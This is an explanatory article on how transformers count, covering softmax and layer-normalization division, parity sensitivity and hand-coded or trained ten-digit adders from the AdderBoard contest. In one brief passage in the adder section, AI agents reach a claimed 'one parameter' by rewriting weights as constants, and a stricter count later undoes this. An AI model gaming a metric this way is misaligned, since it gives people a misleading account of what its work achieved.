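Some tasks do not require undoing the division. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) describes a compiler that turns small counting programs into the weights of softmax transformers. At position $i$, a head that attends equally to BOS and every token since outputs each count divided by $i+1$. A program that checks brackets has to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both counts have the same divisor, so their difference has the right sign, and layer normalization can then remove the scale. The comparison may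 overwrite the counts.

Recovering the number is harder. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) do it by letting a token attend only to its own copies and using an MLP to invert a function of the form $1/x$. The MLP's width grows linearly with context length, and they argue that this growth is necessary at the precision they require. If the output only has to round to the right whole number, about $\sqrt L$ linear pieces are enough to approximate $1/x$ for counts up to $L$.

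### The histogram task

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) examines how a trained model divides this work between attention and the MLP. In its histogram task, the model must output, for every token, how often that token occurs in the sequence. For A B D D B B, the answer is 1 3 2 2 3 3. The main experiments used sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32, and models with one mixing layer, one MLP and no positional embeddings. The versions differed in whether they had a softmax or a BOS token, and some replaced attention with a learned mixing matrix that does not depend on the tokens' identities. Behrens and colleagues trained each version five times at every combination of 14 embedding sizes and 14 hidden-layer sizes.

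One of two counting strategies, *relation-based counting*, uses the dot product between queries and keys to compare each token with all the others. If BOS gets the same score as a matching token and everything else scores far lower, a token that occurs $n$ times gives BOS a $1/(n+1)$ share of its attention, whichever letter it is. One direction in the residual stream then carries the count for the whole alphabet, so one hidden neuron is enough. The output layer has a separate logit for each possible count and only has to make the right one highest in each interval, so it doesn't need to compute a reciprocal.

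*Inventory-based counting* gives every letter its own hidden neuron. Suppose the letters' embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors, and each position in a ten-letter sequence adds the average of all ten embeddings to its own. If B occurs three times, the residual stream at each B has a component of 1.3 in B's direction. The neuron for B subtracts 1 and outputs 0.3. The other neurons also subtract 1 and output zero, because no letter's share of the average can exceed 1. This method needs no comparison in the attention layer, but it uses 32 neurons instead of one.

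A softmax without BOS blocks the first strategy. Its weights add up to one, so a component that all tokens share arrives with the same size whatever the sequence, and it can't carry a count. Softmax attention without BOS came close to perfect accuracy only when the embedding and the hidden layer both had about as many dimensions as the alphabet has letters. Three of the models that Behrens and colleagues inspected show the difference:

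| Mixing layer | Embedding dimension | Hidden neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention with BOS | 45 | 2 | 99.9% |
| Softmax attention without BOS | 32 | 32 | 99.47% |
| Fixed mixing matrix with softmax | 64 | 64 | 100% |

With one hidden neuron and no BOS token, the model without a softmax in its attention did about as well as the versions that had BOS, because its attention weights don't have to sum to 1.

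To test what the MLP of the BOS model responds to, Behrens and colleagues fed it artificial mixtures of embeddings. The predicted count followed the share of BOS and hardly depended on the other letters in the mixture. The attention pattern differed from the hand-built one in that tokens gave less attention to their own copies than to other letters. With the length fixed at ten, more copies mean fewer other letters drawing attention away from BOS. The share of BOS should therefore rise with the count instead of falling as in the hand-built pattern, but the MLP can read out the count either way.

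A sharp softmax also helps when the embedding has fewer dimensions than the alphabet has letters. The letters' embeddings then overlap, so other letters interfere with each letter's count. The softmax reduces this interference by suppressing attention on letters that don't match, which lets hand-set weights solve the task with an embedding dimension that grows only with the logarithm of the alphabet size. Behrens and colleagues wrote down a four-dimensional solution, but training never found one, possibly because it requires such high numerical precision. Yehudai and colleagues saw accuracy drop in small trained transformers once the vocabulary size exceeded the embedding dimension. Behrens and colleagues found nearly perfect models with embeddings smaller than the alphabet, but those models had to distinguish only ten possible counts, so they could tolerate more interference.

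### What it costs to read off a number

The steps of $n/(n+\gamma)$ shrink as $n$ grows. A linear read-out that must produce the count as a number cannot tolerate these uneven steps, although a classifier with one output per count can. Shaffy and colleagues worked out how this affects a head that counts the spaces in a text. Their model uses one embedding for all letters, another for spaces and a third for an end marker. The end marker supplies the query and also serves as the fallback token. The model has one head and no MLP, residual connection or positional embedding, and its query, key and value matrices are identity matrices.

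An input has $n$ spaces and $m$ letters, with $n + m \le L$. The model's prediction is $u\cdot h$, where $h$ is the head's output and $u$ is the read-out vector. The model counts correctly if the prediction is within 1/2 of $n$ for every such input. Shaffy and colleagues define the norm budget as the smallest limit on the length of every trainable vector that still permits correct counting.

Without a softmax, each space adds the same vector to the output, so one fixed read-out gives the exact count at any length $L$.

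**The segment.** With a softmax, the output for a text of spaces only lies on the straight segment between the end marker's embedding and the space's. Its position along the segment is $n/(n+\gamma)$. In the simplest construction, spaces and letters score 0, the end marker scores $\ln\gamma$, and the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\gamma\, n}{n+m+\gamma}$$

The largest error is $L^2/(L+\gamma)$, so correct rounding requires $\gamma > 2L^2 - L$. For $L = 100$, $\gamma$ must exceed 19,900, which corresponds to a score gap of 9.9 in favour of the end marker. All the counts from 0 to 100 then lie within the first 0.5 percent of the segment, where the steps are nearly equal. The attention pattern would look like near-hard selection of the end marker, even though the remaining half percent of attention encodes the count. A more careful calibration lowers the required $\gamma$, but not below about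 $L^2/4$.

The read-out has to magnify these tiny steps by a factor of about $\gamma$. This factor is the dot product of two trainable vectors, the read-out and the space embedding, so each can contribute a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$. In the simple construction, both vectors have a length of about 141 for $L = 100$, and these lengths grow in proportion to $L$. The score gap grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$.

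**The arc.** Placing layer normalization after attention cancels the softmax's division, since rescaling a vector to a fixed length removes any common divisor. The output points along $A + nC$, where $A$ comes from the end marker and $C$ from one space. (The letter embedding can be chosen so that centring removes it.) If $A$ and $C$ are at right angles and $\omega$ is the length of $C$ divided by that of $A$, the outputs lie on a circular arc at the angle $\arctan(\omega n)$. Reading off the component along $C$ gives

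$$\hat y = \frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2 n^2}}$$

which is the saturation curve of layer normalization with $1/\omega$ as the reference. The error is at most $\omega^2n^3/2$, so $\omega = L^{-3/2}$ is small enough. For $L = 100$ this is 0.001, and the prediction for 100 spaces is 99.504. The read-out magnifies by 1,000 instead of 19,900.

The counts can spread further along the arc than in the softmax before the steps become uneven, because they raise the normalization's divisor less. When the spaces contribute one tenth as much as the end marker, the softmax divisor rises by 10 percent. The normalization divisor rises by only 0.5 percent, because the two contributions are at right angles.

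Normalization helps only if a learned gain shares the magnification with the read-out. Without gain or bias, normalization fixes the length of the vector entering the read-out, so the read-out must supply the full factor of $L^{3/2}$ alone, which is worse than having no normalization. A learned gain multiplies the read-out component by component, so the gain and the read-out each need to supply only about the square root, $L^{3/4}$. This is the slowest growth of any softmax version in the paper, even though normalization seems to remove the magnitude that encodes the count.

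When normalization without a learned gain comes before attention, the cap on the score gap keeps $\gamma$ at or below $e^{2\sqrt d}$, but counting to $L$ requires a $\gamma$ of at least about $L^2/4$. No read-out can therefore count past 110 with 16 dimensions, or past about 6,000 with 64. Adding a learned gain restores a budget proportional to $L$.

These results assume exact arithmetic and a stability constant $\epsilon$ of zero. They concern which weights exist, and Shaffy and colleagues tested separately which of those weights training produces.

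### What training finds

One experiment capped the norm of every trainable vector in a 16-dimensional model and tested $L$ = 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on up to 20,000 to find the largest $L$ at which training still produced perfect rounding on all inputs. Each table cell gives the $L$ that hand-set weights guarantee, followed by the $L$ that training reached.

| Cap on each vector | No normalization | Bare, after attention | Learned gain, after attention |
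|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 / 10 | 11 / 20 | 43 / 100 |
| 100 | 169 / 100 | 54 / 100 | 928 / 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,705 / 1,000 | 251 / 500 | 20,000 / 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 5,120 / 1,000 | 524 / 1,000 | 86,535 / 10,000 |

The theory predicts that the reachable length grows as the cap to the power 1, 2/3 and 4/3 in the three columns. The fitted exponents were 1.00, 0.68 and 1.00, excluding the last row, where the optimizer fell far short of known solutions. The experiment therefore supports the first two predictions but not the third, which is for the learned gain. The learned gain still gave the longest reachable length at every cap.

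A second experiment, with bare normalization after attention, compared the numerical read-out with a classifier. At $L = 1{,}000$, the numerical read-out packed all 1,001 counts into an arc of 0.0002 radians, where the curve is almost straight, while the classifier spread them over 1.7 radians and kept its output vectors short. Saturation pushes the counts together but preserves their order, which is all a classifier needs. In exact arithmetic, a classifier can also count past the cap that applies when bare normalization comes before attention.

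The classifier must store a separate vector for each count, and its margins are small. The smallest gap between the highest-scoring count and the next highest fell from about $10^{-3}$ at $L = 100$ to $10^{-6}$ at $L = 1{,}000$. Training failed without an extra learned factor that multiplied all the output logits, and even with it, only one of three runs at $L = 1{,}000$ passed the check on all inputs.

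The model without normalization had a different difficulty. Shaffy and colleagues trained it with Adam, a form of gradient descent, for 20 million steps at $L = 250$ and 100 million at $L = 500$. Its rounded predictions were correct for 97 to 99 percent of held-out inputs on average, but only one of the six runs at $L = 250$ got every input right. The vectors reached the minimum necessary length early, but $\gamma$ grew far more slowly, so the weights can be large enough for counting while the score gap is still too small. Raising $\gamma$ alone lowers every prediction, and lengthening the read-out alone raises them all, so the error falls only if the two change together. Shaffy and colleagues suggest that this coordination is hard to achieve with gradient descent.

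They also looked for crowded counts in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. In its last layer, the representations of neighbouring counts were less than half as far apart between 91 and 100 as between 1 and 10. The segment formula doesn't explain this. All the prompts had the same number of items, so the formula predicts equal steps between neighbouring counts if the counted items and the others get equal scores.

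### Removing both divisions

If the divisions are the obstacle, removing them should help. Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) report a large improvement from doing so in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*. The input is a grid of cells, each in one of ten colours. For each cell, the model must output the number of cells of that colour, or zero if the cell is black. They trained one-layer encoders on grids of up to 6×6 cells and tested them on larger ones.

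| Version | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 32.5% | 25.1% | 25.4% | 31.1% |
| No softmax, no layer normalization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No softmax, normalization after attention only | 99.97% | 98.5% | 80.9% | 30.2% |
| No softmax, normalization after the feed-forward layer only | 97.5% | 75.5% | 40.5% | 28.3% |

The version in the second row stayed perfect up to 100×100. Its head learned to give every cell of the same colour a weight of about 0.23 and other cells almost zero, so the output was proportional to the count. Multiplying by a constant then gave the answer. Shaffy and colleagues later proved that this linear solution works at any length.

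Between the first two rows, Ouellette and colleagues removed the softmax from attention, removed both layer normalizations, and replaced the two-layer feed-forward network with a single linear layer. They then restored the normalizations one at a time, but never restored the softmax alone. The lower rows therefore isolate the harm from normalization, while the case against softmax rests on the argument that if a head attends only to cells of one colour, their weights add up to one however many cells there are.

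That argument holds for an encoder with neither positions nor a fallback token, and Ouellette and colleagues describe only the colour vectors as input. Like the cumulative-sum model, such an encoder gives the same output for a list and the same list repeated, so it cannot count at varying lengths. Softmax doesn't always prevent counting, since the histogram models counted almost perfectly with BOS, although only at one fixed length.

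The normalization results are also more consistent with the arc than they seem. Ouellette and colleagues found that the network kept the standard deviation of its vectors near 0.001 before normalization, so dividing by it amounted to multiplying by a roughly fixed number. On 12×12 grids, predictions tended to be wrong when the standard deviation rose above that value. An arc fitted to one range fails in a similar way outside it. With $\omega = 0.001$, the arc is accurate enough for counting to 100 but predicts 371 for 400 items. Shaffy and colleagues show that normalization can reduce the resources needed to count up to a chosen length, while the grid experiment tests what happens beyond that length.

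### Parity and the fading answer

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so a count that is off by one gives the wrong result. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that in a broad class of transformers, changing one input symbol changes the output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the input length. Such a model can still be right every time, but its confidence must fall as the input gets longer.

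In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer of this kind by hand, with two layers, two heads per layer and nine dimensions. A classification token occupies position 0 and is included in $n$, the total number of positions. The positional encoding gives each position $i$ the number $i/n$ and a sign, +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones.

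1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions. If there are $k$ ones, it delivers $k/n$, and it also delivers $1/n$ from the classification token.
2. The MLP compares $k/n$ with $i/n$ at every position. Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce a marker of size $1/n$ where $i = k$ and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other even ones. Both average the marker, and their outputs enter with opposite signs. The result is positive if the marked position is odd.

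For the string 011 there are four positions and two ones, so the marker appears at position 2. The head that favours even positions gives it more weight, and the final output is negative, meaning even. When $n$ is even, the final output is

$$s = \pm\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. One factor of $1/n$ comes from the marker and the other from the second averaging. The probability of the right answer, with $c = 1$, fades quickly:

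| Positions $n$ | Size of $s$ | Probability of the right answer | $s$ after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.5038 | 0.979 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.50004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.5000004 | 0.0005 |

Chiang and Cholak restore the confidence through the division in layer normalization. They add a layer that leaves only $s$ and $-s$ in the stream, with zeros elsewhere, so that layer normalization with $\epsilon = 0$ preserves the sign of $s$ and gives an output whose size doesn't depend on $|s|$. A large enough output weight then brings the probability as close to 1 as desired. The last column gives the normalized value for the pair $(s, -s)$ alone with the usual $\epsilon$, which dominates the denominator well before $n$ reaches 100. In their tests of the full construction, normalization with a positive $\epsilon$ helped, but the loss still rose toward that of a coin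 toss as strings grew longer.

A transformer can also keep the answer sharp without layer normalization. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction that does this, with a positional encoding that doesn't depend on the input length. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that one layer is never enough and construct a four-layer version that also works with the causal mask of language models. One of its heads gives each 1 in the string a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of $\alpha/n$, with $\alpha$ a small constant. The 1s' share of the attention is then $k/(k+\alpha(n-k)/n)$, which is the fallback formula with the 0s together acting as the fallback token. A later head uses this share to attend to position $k$ and reads off whether that position is even. This later head's score gaps grow at least as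 fast as $n^6$, so softmax saturation provides the sharpness that Chiang and Cholak got from normalization. The positional encodings have to grow with position to produce such gaps.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to compute parity, even with the same layers, heads and positional encodings as their hand-built model. When they varied only the weight that produces $k/n$ in the hand-built model, the loss oscillated rapidly around the weight's correct value. It oscillates because a small change in the weight can flip the answer. If the weight is 2 percent too large and the string has 50 ones, the marker moves from position 50 to position 51. The loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no useful direction.

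Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that this is not specific to one construction. Their central quantity is average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For $n$ input bits, parity has an average sensitivity of $n$, the highest possible. Reporting the majority has an average sensitivity proportional to $\sqrt n$, and reporting the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

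They first show that high sensitivity requires either large weights and embeddings or layer normalization that divides by very small numbers, which amplifies small differences. For parity with bounded weights and embeddings, the average squared amplification must grow almost as fast as $\sqrt n$. For majority and first-bit, the bound does not require this average to grow.

The second theorem concerns the sharpness of the solution, measured by how much the output changes when every weight moves slightly in a random direction. For a wide network that computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1, the average squared change approaches 1 on long inputs, however small the movement. A network that always outputs 0 has the same squared error. Almost all weights near any exact solution therefore give nearly useless answers once the input is long enough, because a small change to the weights disturbs the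 amplification the answer depends on.

Transformers can still learn parity on short strings. Hahn and Rofin trained each transformer on strings of one length, from 4 to 30, and analysed the runs that converged. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, and stayed orders of magnitude lower for majority, first-bit and the mean. Models with smaller weights had stronger amplification, and longer strings required larger weights or stronger amplification.

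Averaged over 39 successful runs on inputs of length 25, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped and amplification rose slightly but abruptly. Weight decay then shrank the weights, and amplification grew exponentially to compensate. These trained models appear to rely on layer normalization's division, although the evidence comes from correlations across runs and training steps, not from intervening on the normalization scale. The theorems cover encoders on very long inputs and describe the loss landscape, but not how training moves through it.

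Writing out intermediate results removes the difficulty. If the model outputs the running parity after every bit, each step depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input, so its sensitivity stays constant. Models trained this way showed low sharpness even on inputs of around 300 bits.

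## Ten-digit addition in under a hundred parameters

Addition can be as sensitive to its input as parity. The sums 9,999,999,998 + 1 and 9,999,999,999 + 1 differ in one input digit, but their answers differ in every digit because the second sum carries through all ten places. Writing the answer from right to left removes this difficulty, just as writing out the running parity does for parity. Each new digit then depends only on the current pair of digits and whether the previous pair produced a carry. Very small transformers can add this way, and entrants in a public contest in 2026 tried to find how small they can be.

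### The contest and its records

Dimitris Papailiopoulos used the same prompt to ask two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then set up a leaderboard, AdderBoard, where other people and their AI agents soon submitted far smaller models.

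An entry must have at least one self-attention layer and write its answer one token at a time, taking each digit it has written as further input. The code around the network must be generic, so it can't pair up digits or keep track of carries. The test consists of 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, such as the longest carry chains. Papailiopoulos counts a parameter once even if the network uses it in several places, and doesn't count fixed sinusoidal position codes.

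Random pairs seldom test long carries. Only about one pair in 45,000 has a carry that passes through five or more places in a row, so a set of 10,000 has roughly a one in five chance of containing one. The ten edge cases are therefore the main test of long carries, but a model could fail all ten and still pass the 99 percent mark.

AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-coded models separately. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026; Claude is Anthropic's AI model) reports a trained model with 57 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the newest hand-coded record, a 5-parameter adder that an AI agent designed in eight minutes. The adder got all 10,010 test sums right on each of three random seeds.

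These totals depend heavily on what counts as a parameter. The hand-coded adder *TinyAdder* has versions with 95, 36 and 9 parameters, and according to its file header, the smallest pushes the rules. Ganesan reports that agents in a later session got down to "one parameter" by rewriting four weights as constants in the Python code. A stricter count put the total back at five. Under the rules of a sister contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, frozen parameters and most stored constants also count. Whatever its exact size, a hand-coded adder is good evidence of what an architecture can represent.

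### Reading digits as a decimal

The 36-parameter version of TinyAdder, which AdderBoard lists under the user name alexlitz, assembles the whole sum as one number inside the network and then reads off its digits, without computing any carries.

The building block is ALiBi, which encodes position by subtracting a fixed amount $m$ from an attention score for every step between query and key. This multiplies the weight of a token $k$ steps back by $e^{-mk}$. With $m = \ln 10 \approx 2.303$, the factor is $10^{-k}$, so attention falls tenfold per position, as place value does in a decimal number.

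Take the number 472, written with its last digit first as 2 7 4, and a head positioned at the 4. If the scores are otherwise equal and each value vector is just the digit, the head outputs

$$\frac{4\cdot 1 + 7\cdot 0.1 + 2\cdot 0.01}{1 + 0.1 + 0.01} = \frac{4.72}{1.11} \approx 4.25$$

The output contains all three digits, although the 4 gets 90 percent of the attention and a plot of the pattern would suggest that the head uses almost nothing else. The weights depend only on distance and are the same for every number, so the head does not select a position.

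The entry itself writes its numbers in the normal order, where the tenfold decay would favour the wrong end. As *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains, it therefore applies the decay to the distance from a marker:

1. In the first layer, a head at each digit attends to the markers before it, which are BOS, the plus sign and the equals sign. Its attention to a marker falls tenfold per step, which gives each digit its place value. Padding every number to ten digits puts the markers exactly 11 positions apart, so the scale can restart at each one.
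2. The MLP multiplies each digit by its place value. It can do this because it uses a gated activation, which multiplies two linear functions of the input.
3. A second-layer head attends equally to all positions and averages these products. Digits of the answer that the model has already written count negatively, so the average represents the part of the sum still to be written.
4. The last MLP compares this remainder with every candidate digit and gives the highest output logit to the closest.

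For 472 + 385, the remainder starts at 857. A candidate digit $d$ in the hundreds place stands for $(d+0.5)\times 100$, so 8 is chosen because its value, 850, is nearest to 857. Subtracting 800 leaves 57, and 5 is chosen for the tens place because it stands for 55. Adding 0.5 makes the nearest candidate the digit obtained by rounding down. In the units place, the remainder 7 is exactly halfway between 6.5 and 7.5, the values for 6 and 7, so the last digit needs an extra nudge upward.

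The average in step 3 has a divisor that grows as the answer gets longer. As in the bracket-checking program in the previous section, another head measures the same divisor and the network applies it to the candidates too, so the divisor cancels from the comparison.

### Anchoring the softmax

The place values also have to be exact, and here the ordinary softmax gets in the way. A weight that should fall tenfold per step is always relative to the other weights, which are changing as well. The 36-parameter adder uses a variant called softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

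$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The 1 has the same effect as a fallback token with a score of 0 and a value of zero. The 1 alone doesn't make the marker's weight fall tenfold at each step. If the marker's score starts at 0, its weights at successive positions are 0.5, 0.091 and 0.0099, so the first step divides the weight by 5.5 instead of 10. The entry therefore lowers the marker's score by 30. The score's exponential is then at most $e^{-30}$, about $10^{-13}$, so the denominator is 1 to about thirteen decimal places and each weight is almost exactly a tenth of the one before. Shaffy and colleagues' counting head used a dominant end marker in the same way to keep its steps even.

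A 33-parameter entry by fblissjr goes further in this direction, to judge by the description on AdderBoard, which lists "e^80 softmax anchoring" among its tricks. The phrase most naturally means that one token, the anchor, has a score of 80, while the scores that matter are near 0. Every other weight is then

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{80}+\sum_{k} e^{s_k}} \approx e^{s_j-80}$$

where the sum runs over the other tokens. This is a softmax with its normalization effectively switched off. If the anchor's own value vector is zero, the head outputs a weighted sum instead of a weighted average, multiplied by the constant $e^{-80}$, which later weights can undo. In double precision, a lead of about 40 would already be enough to make the other terms vanish from the denominator by rounding. This is the opposite use of rounding from exact selection, where the rivals' contributions to the output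 must vanish too. Here those tiny contributions are the signal.

The anchor's weight would print as 1.000, and everything the head computes would be in the remaining $10^{-35}$ or so.

### Where float32 fails

AdderBoard marks both entries as needing float64 (64-bit double precision). Language models usually run in 32 bits or fewer.

The 36-parameter adder has to store an eleven-digit sum in a single activation. Float32 keeps about seven significant digits, and near ten billion its neighbouring values are 1,024 apart, so it would lose the last three digits of the sum and part of the fourth from the end. Neighbouring float64 values there are about 0.000002 apart.

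The 33-parameter entry uses ALiBi for what its description calls a "prefix sum for carry". A decimal reading of the lower digits does contain the carry. Write $t_j$ for the sum of the two digits in place $j$, counting from zero at the right. Place $i$ receives a carry exactly when

$$t_{i-1} + \frac{t_{i-2}}{10} + \frac{t_{i-3}}{100} + \dots \;\ge\; 10$$

Two ReLU units can test for this, since $\max(0, x-a) - \max(0, x-b)$ is zero below $a$ and constant above $b$. But the hardest case is a carry into the eleventh digit, where the left side may be 9.999999999 when no carry is due and 10 when one is. Neighbouring float32 values near 10 are about a millionth apart, so both round to 10. Anchoring would make the precision problem worse, because at a scale of $e^{-80}$, a digit nine places down has a weight of about $2\times10^{-44}$, only 13 times the smallest positive number float32 can store.

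Pretrained language models have a related problem. *When Attention Goes Blind* reports that limited precision sets a large fraction of ALiBi's attention weights to zero, so the affected heads cannot attend to part of the input. In training experiments with 148-million-parameter models, this hurt the retrieval of specific tokens much more than standard benchmark scores. The adders' sequences are short enough that the tenfold decay alone would not reach zero in float32. The adders fail before that point because their answers depend on digits that rounding removes.

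Alexlitz doubts that training could find the 36-parameter solution. Scores that extreme would probably make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in double precision.

### One pair at a time

Most hand-coded entries avoid such large numbers by handling one pair of digits at a time. In *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder (&lt;100 params)*, Arch222 describes one with 22 counted parameters that solved all 100,000 held-out sums. It writes the numbers with the last digit first, so that the two digits needed next are always 22 and 10 positions back. Its heads find these digits with RoPE, a position code that rotates queries and keys so that attention scores depend on distance. The MLP works out the carry with thresholds. The design supports only ten digits, and a longer number would change those distances. Liu writes in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that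 softmax attention is poor at reading from a few fixed offsets like this.

This adder's RMSNorm would map 1 and 9 to the same output if the digit were the only nonzero component of its vector. Arch222 prevents this with a "large constant embedding channel", the same linearizing device that Ni and colleagues analysed. The constant keeps the divisor nearly the same for every digit, so normalization does essentially none of the computation. If the constant is 1,000, for example, the divisor for a 9 is only 0.004 percent larger than for a 0.

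A constant channel can also help with reading out the answer. Several entries, including those with 20 and 28 parameters, decode with a parabola. If the stream contains the answer $y$ and a constant 1, the output logit for digit $k$ is

$$2yk - k^2 = y^2 - (y-k)^2$$

which is highest for the $k$ closest to $y$. Suppose a final RMSNorm divides both components by the same number. All ten logits shrink together and the same digit wins, so this read-out is immune to the division.

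A 121-parameter entry by Wonderfall appears to do the reverse, since AdderBoard lists "carry via final norm" among its tricks. The phrase could mean that the gain of the last RMSNorm scales the carry component to the right size before the read-out, which would be a linear step that only saves parameters. It could also mean that the network computes by division, with the carry changing the divisor and so altering the other components' outputs, as in the XOR example.

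### Five weights

Ganesan's 5-parameter adder is the clearest example here of a softmax used as a computational step. The input is the first number with its digits reversed, a zero, the second number reversed, another zero, and the answer digits written so far. The position code repeats every 11 positions, so digits with the same place value in the two numbers and the answer get the same code. The layer has two heads.

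Head A attends to the next pair of digits to be added. Both digits have the same key, so the softmax splits its attention evenly between them and returns their average. A gain of 2 turns the average into their sum.

Head B attends to the previous pair and the answer digit that the model has just written. If $t$ is the sum of that pair and $o$ the answer digit, the head yields $(t-o)/3$. This is enough to tell whether a carry is due:

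| Previous pair | Carry into it | Digit written $o$ | $t-o$ | Carry out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | no |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 9 | −1 | no |
| 9 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | yes |
| 7 + 8 | 0 | 5 | 10 | yes |

The difference is 0 or −1 without a carry and 9 or 10 with one. A steep sigmoid with its threshold between the two groups turns the difference into 0 or 1. The model never has to use information from more than one place back. For the last digit of 9,999,999,999 + 1, the previous pair is 9 + 0 and the digit written is 0, so there is a carry. For 9,999,999,998 + 1, the pair is the same but the digit written is 9, so there is no carry.

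With $a$ and $b$ the current pair and $c$ the carry, the output logit for digit $k$ is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}\,(a+b+c-k)\right)$$

The cosine repeats every ten units, so 7 + 8 + 1 = 16 gives the digit 6 its highest possible logit, 1, without any step that subtracts ten.

The last two of the five parameters are the sharpness of the sigmoid and the sharpness of the attention, which is 60. If a score is 60 times the cosine of the difference in position phase, the digits in the right place score 9.5 higher than those in the neighbouring places and together get about 99.98 percent of the attention. This is near-hard selection of a set of tokens with equal scores. The design depends on the equal scores as much as on the sharpness, because it needs averages of two and three tokens. It needs no unusual precision, since no digit sum exceeds 19. The leaked attention changes the sum of a pair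 by a few thousandths at most, and the read-out tolerates an error of nearly half a unit.

The AI agent, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 model, set all five weights itself from the rules of the task. The evidence therefore comes from hand-set weights, regardless of how the idea arose.

### What training found with 57 parameters

Zarechnev and Claude started from a trained adder with 242 parameters and shrank it in twelve steps. At each step they looked for redundancy in the trained weights, imposed a constraint that removed it, and trained again from random weights. The resulting 57-parameter model has one layer, one head, and a five-dimensional residual stream in which two dimensions initially hold the digit and three hold its position. Like Ganesan's adder, it writes numbers with the last digit first.

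The ten digits lie on an arc of a circle of radius 11.07, spaced about 7.7 degrees apart. The circular formula is part of the architecture, and training sets only the radius, the starting angle and the spacing. An earlier version allowed an ellipse, but its two axes differed by less than half a percent.

Placing digits on a circular arc suits addition because the average of two points lies in the direction halfway between them, so its angle depends only on the sum of the two digits. The average of 3 and 5 points the same way as the average of 0 and 8. Their lengths differ, at 10.97 and 9.51, because the average of two points lies further inside the circle when the points are further apart. RMSNorm would remove this difference if applied to the average alone, but in the model the residual stream also contains other components. Zarechnev and Claude don't report testing whether RMSNorm helps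 in this way.

Attention depends only on position. Both numbers use the same position codes, so corresponding digits have equal keys and get equal attention. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the model's predecessor, describes the resulting pattern as a roughly 50/50 average of two digits. Normalization before the attention layer doesn't disturb this pattern. All ten digit vectors have the same length, so the divisor is about 5.2 for every digit in the two numbers and varies with position by less than 1 percent.

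Queries and keys share one matrix, which would make attention symmetric, so the score from position 3 to position 4 would equal the score from 4 to 3. A trained 28-degree rotation of the queries breaks the symmetry and lets the head attend one position ahead.

The MLP has two hidden units with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. According to the guide, the two units in the 67-parameter model form a push-pull pair that detects whether there is a carry. The MLP then writes its result into the stream through the same ten-weight matrix that produces the value vectors and the output logits.

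All three normalizations in the model share one gain vector. Its values are 3.64 and 3.38 for the digit dimensions, 3.18 and 3.57 for the circular part of the position code, and 14.92 for the *position ramp*, a component that rises by 0.15 with each place. The ramp's gain is 4.1 to 4.7 times the others. Before the gain is applied, the ramp peaks at 1.35 in the tenth place, compared with 3.5 for the circular part. The gain raises these values to 20 and about 12, so the ramp becomes the largest part of the position code for the higher places. Zarechnev and Claude call this a position-sensitive gate.

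Long carry chains are so rare in random sums that early versions learned the task in only about one training run in ten. Zarechnev and Claude then chose early training examples so that 80 percent had many carries, and phased those examples out on a fixed schedule. With this change, all three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded. Accuracy typically stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and then jumped, a pattern known as grokking.

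The 57-parameter model solved all 10,010 test sums. Zarechnev and Claude calculate that learning addition takes 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coding it, based on hand-coded adders of 36 to 40 parameters. But the 57-parameter model is more than eleven times the size of Ganesan's adder, which has 5 parameters.

### Readings, retraining and a second model

Zarechnev and Claude report no intervention on the trained weights, such as removing a unit or replacing an activation and measuring the effect. In the code repository, Zarechnev (under the user name evindor) labels the account of the mechanism "weight analysis" and calls the paper a weekend project. The proposed roles rest on quite different kinds of support:

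| Proposed role | Support |
|---|---|
| Attention uses position only | true by construction |
| The rotation makes attention one-directional | follows from the algebra |
| Two hidden units are needed for carries | a version trained with one unit got only 60% of tokens right |
| The two units form a push-pull carry detector | reading of the 67-parameter model's activations |
| The shared gain acts as a position gate | reading of the trained gains |
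| The 57-parameter model passes carries on through its written digits | interpretation |

Retraining with one unit tests whether training can find *some* solution under that constraint, but it doesn't identify what each unit does in the two-unit model. The same kind of comparison gave different results at different model sizes. Sharing one gain vector among the three normalizations severely hurt a six-dimensional model, which reached only 61.5 percent, but didn't hurt a five-dimensional one.

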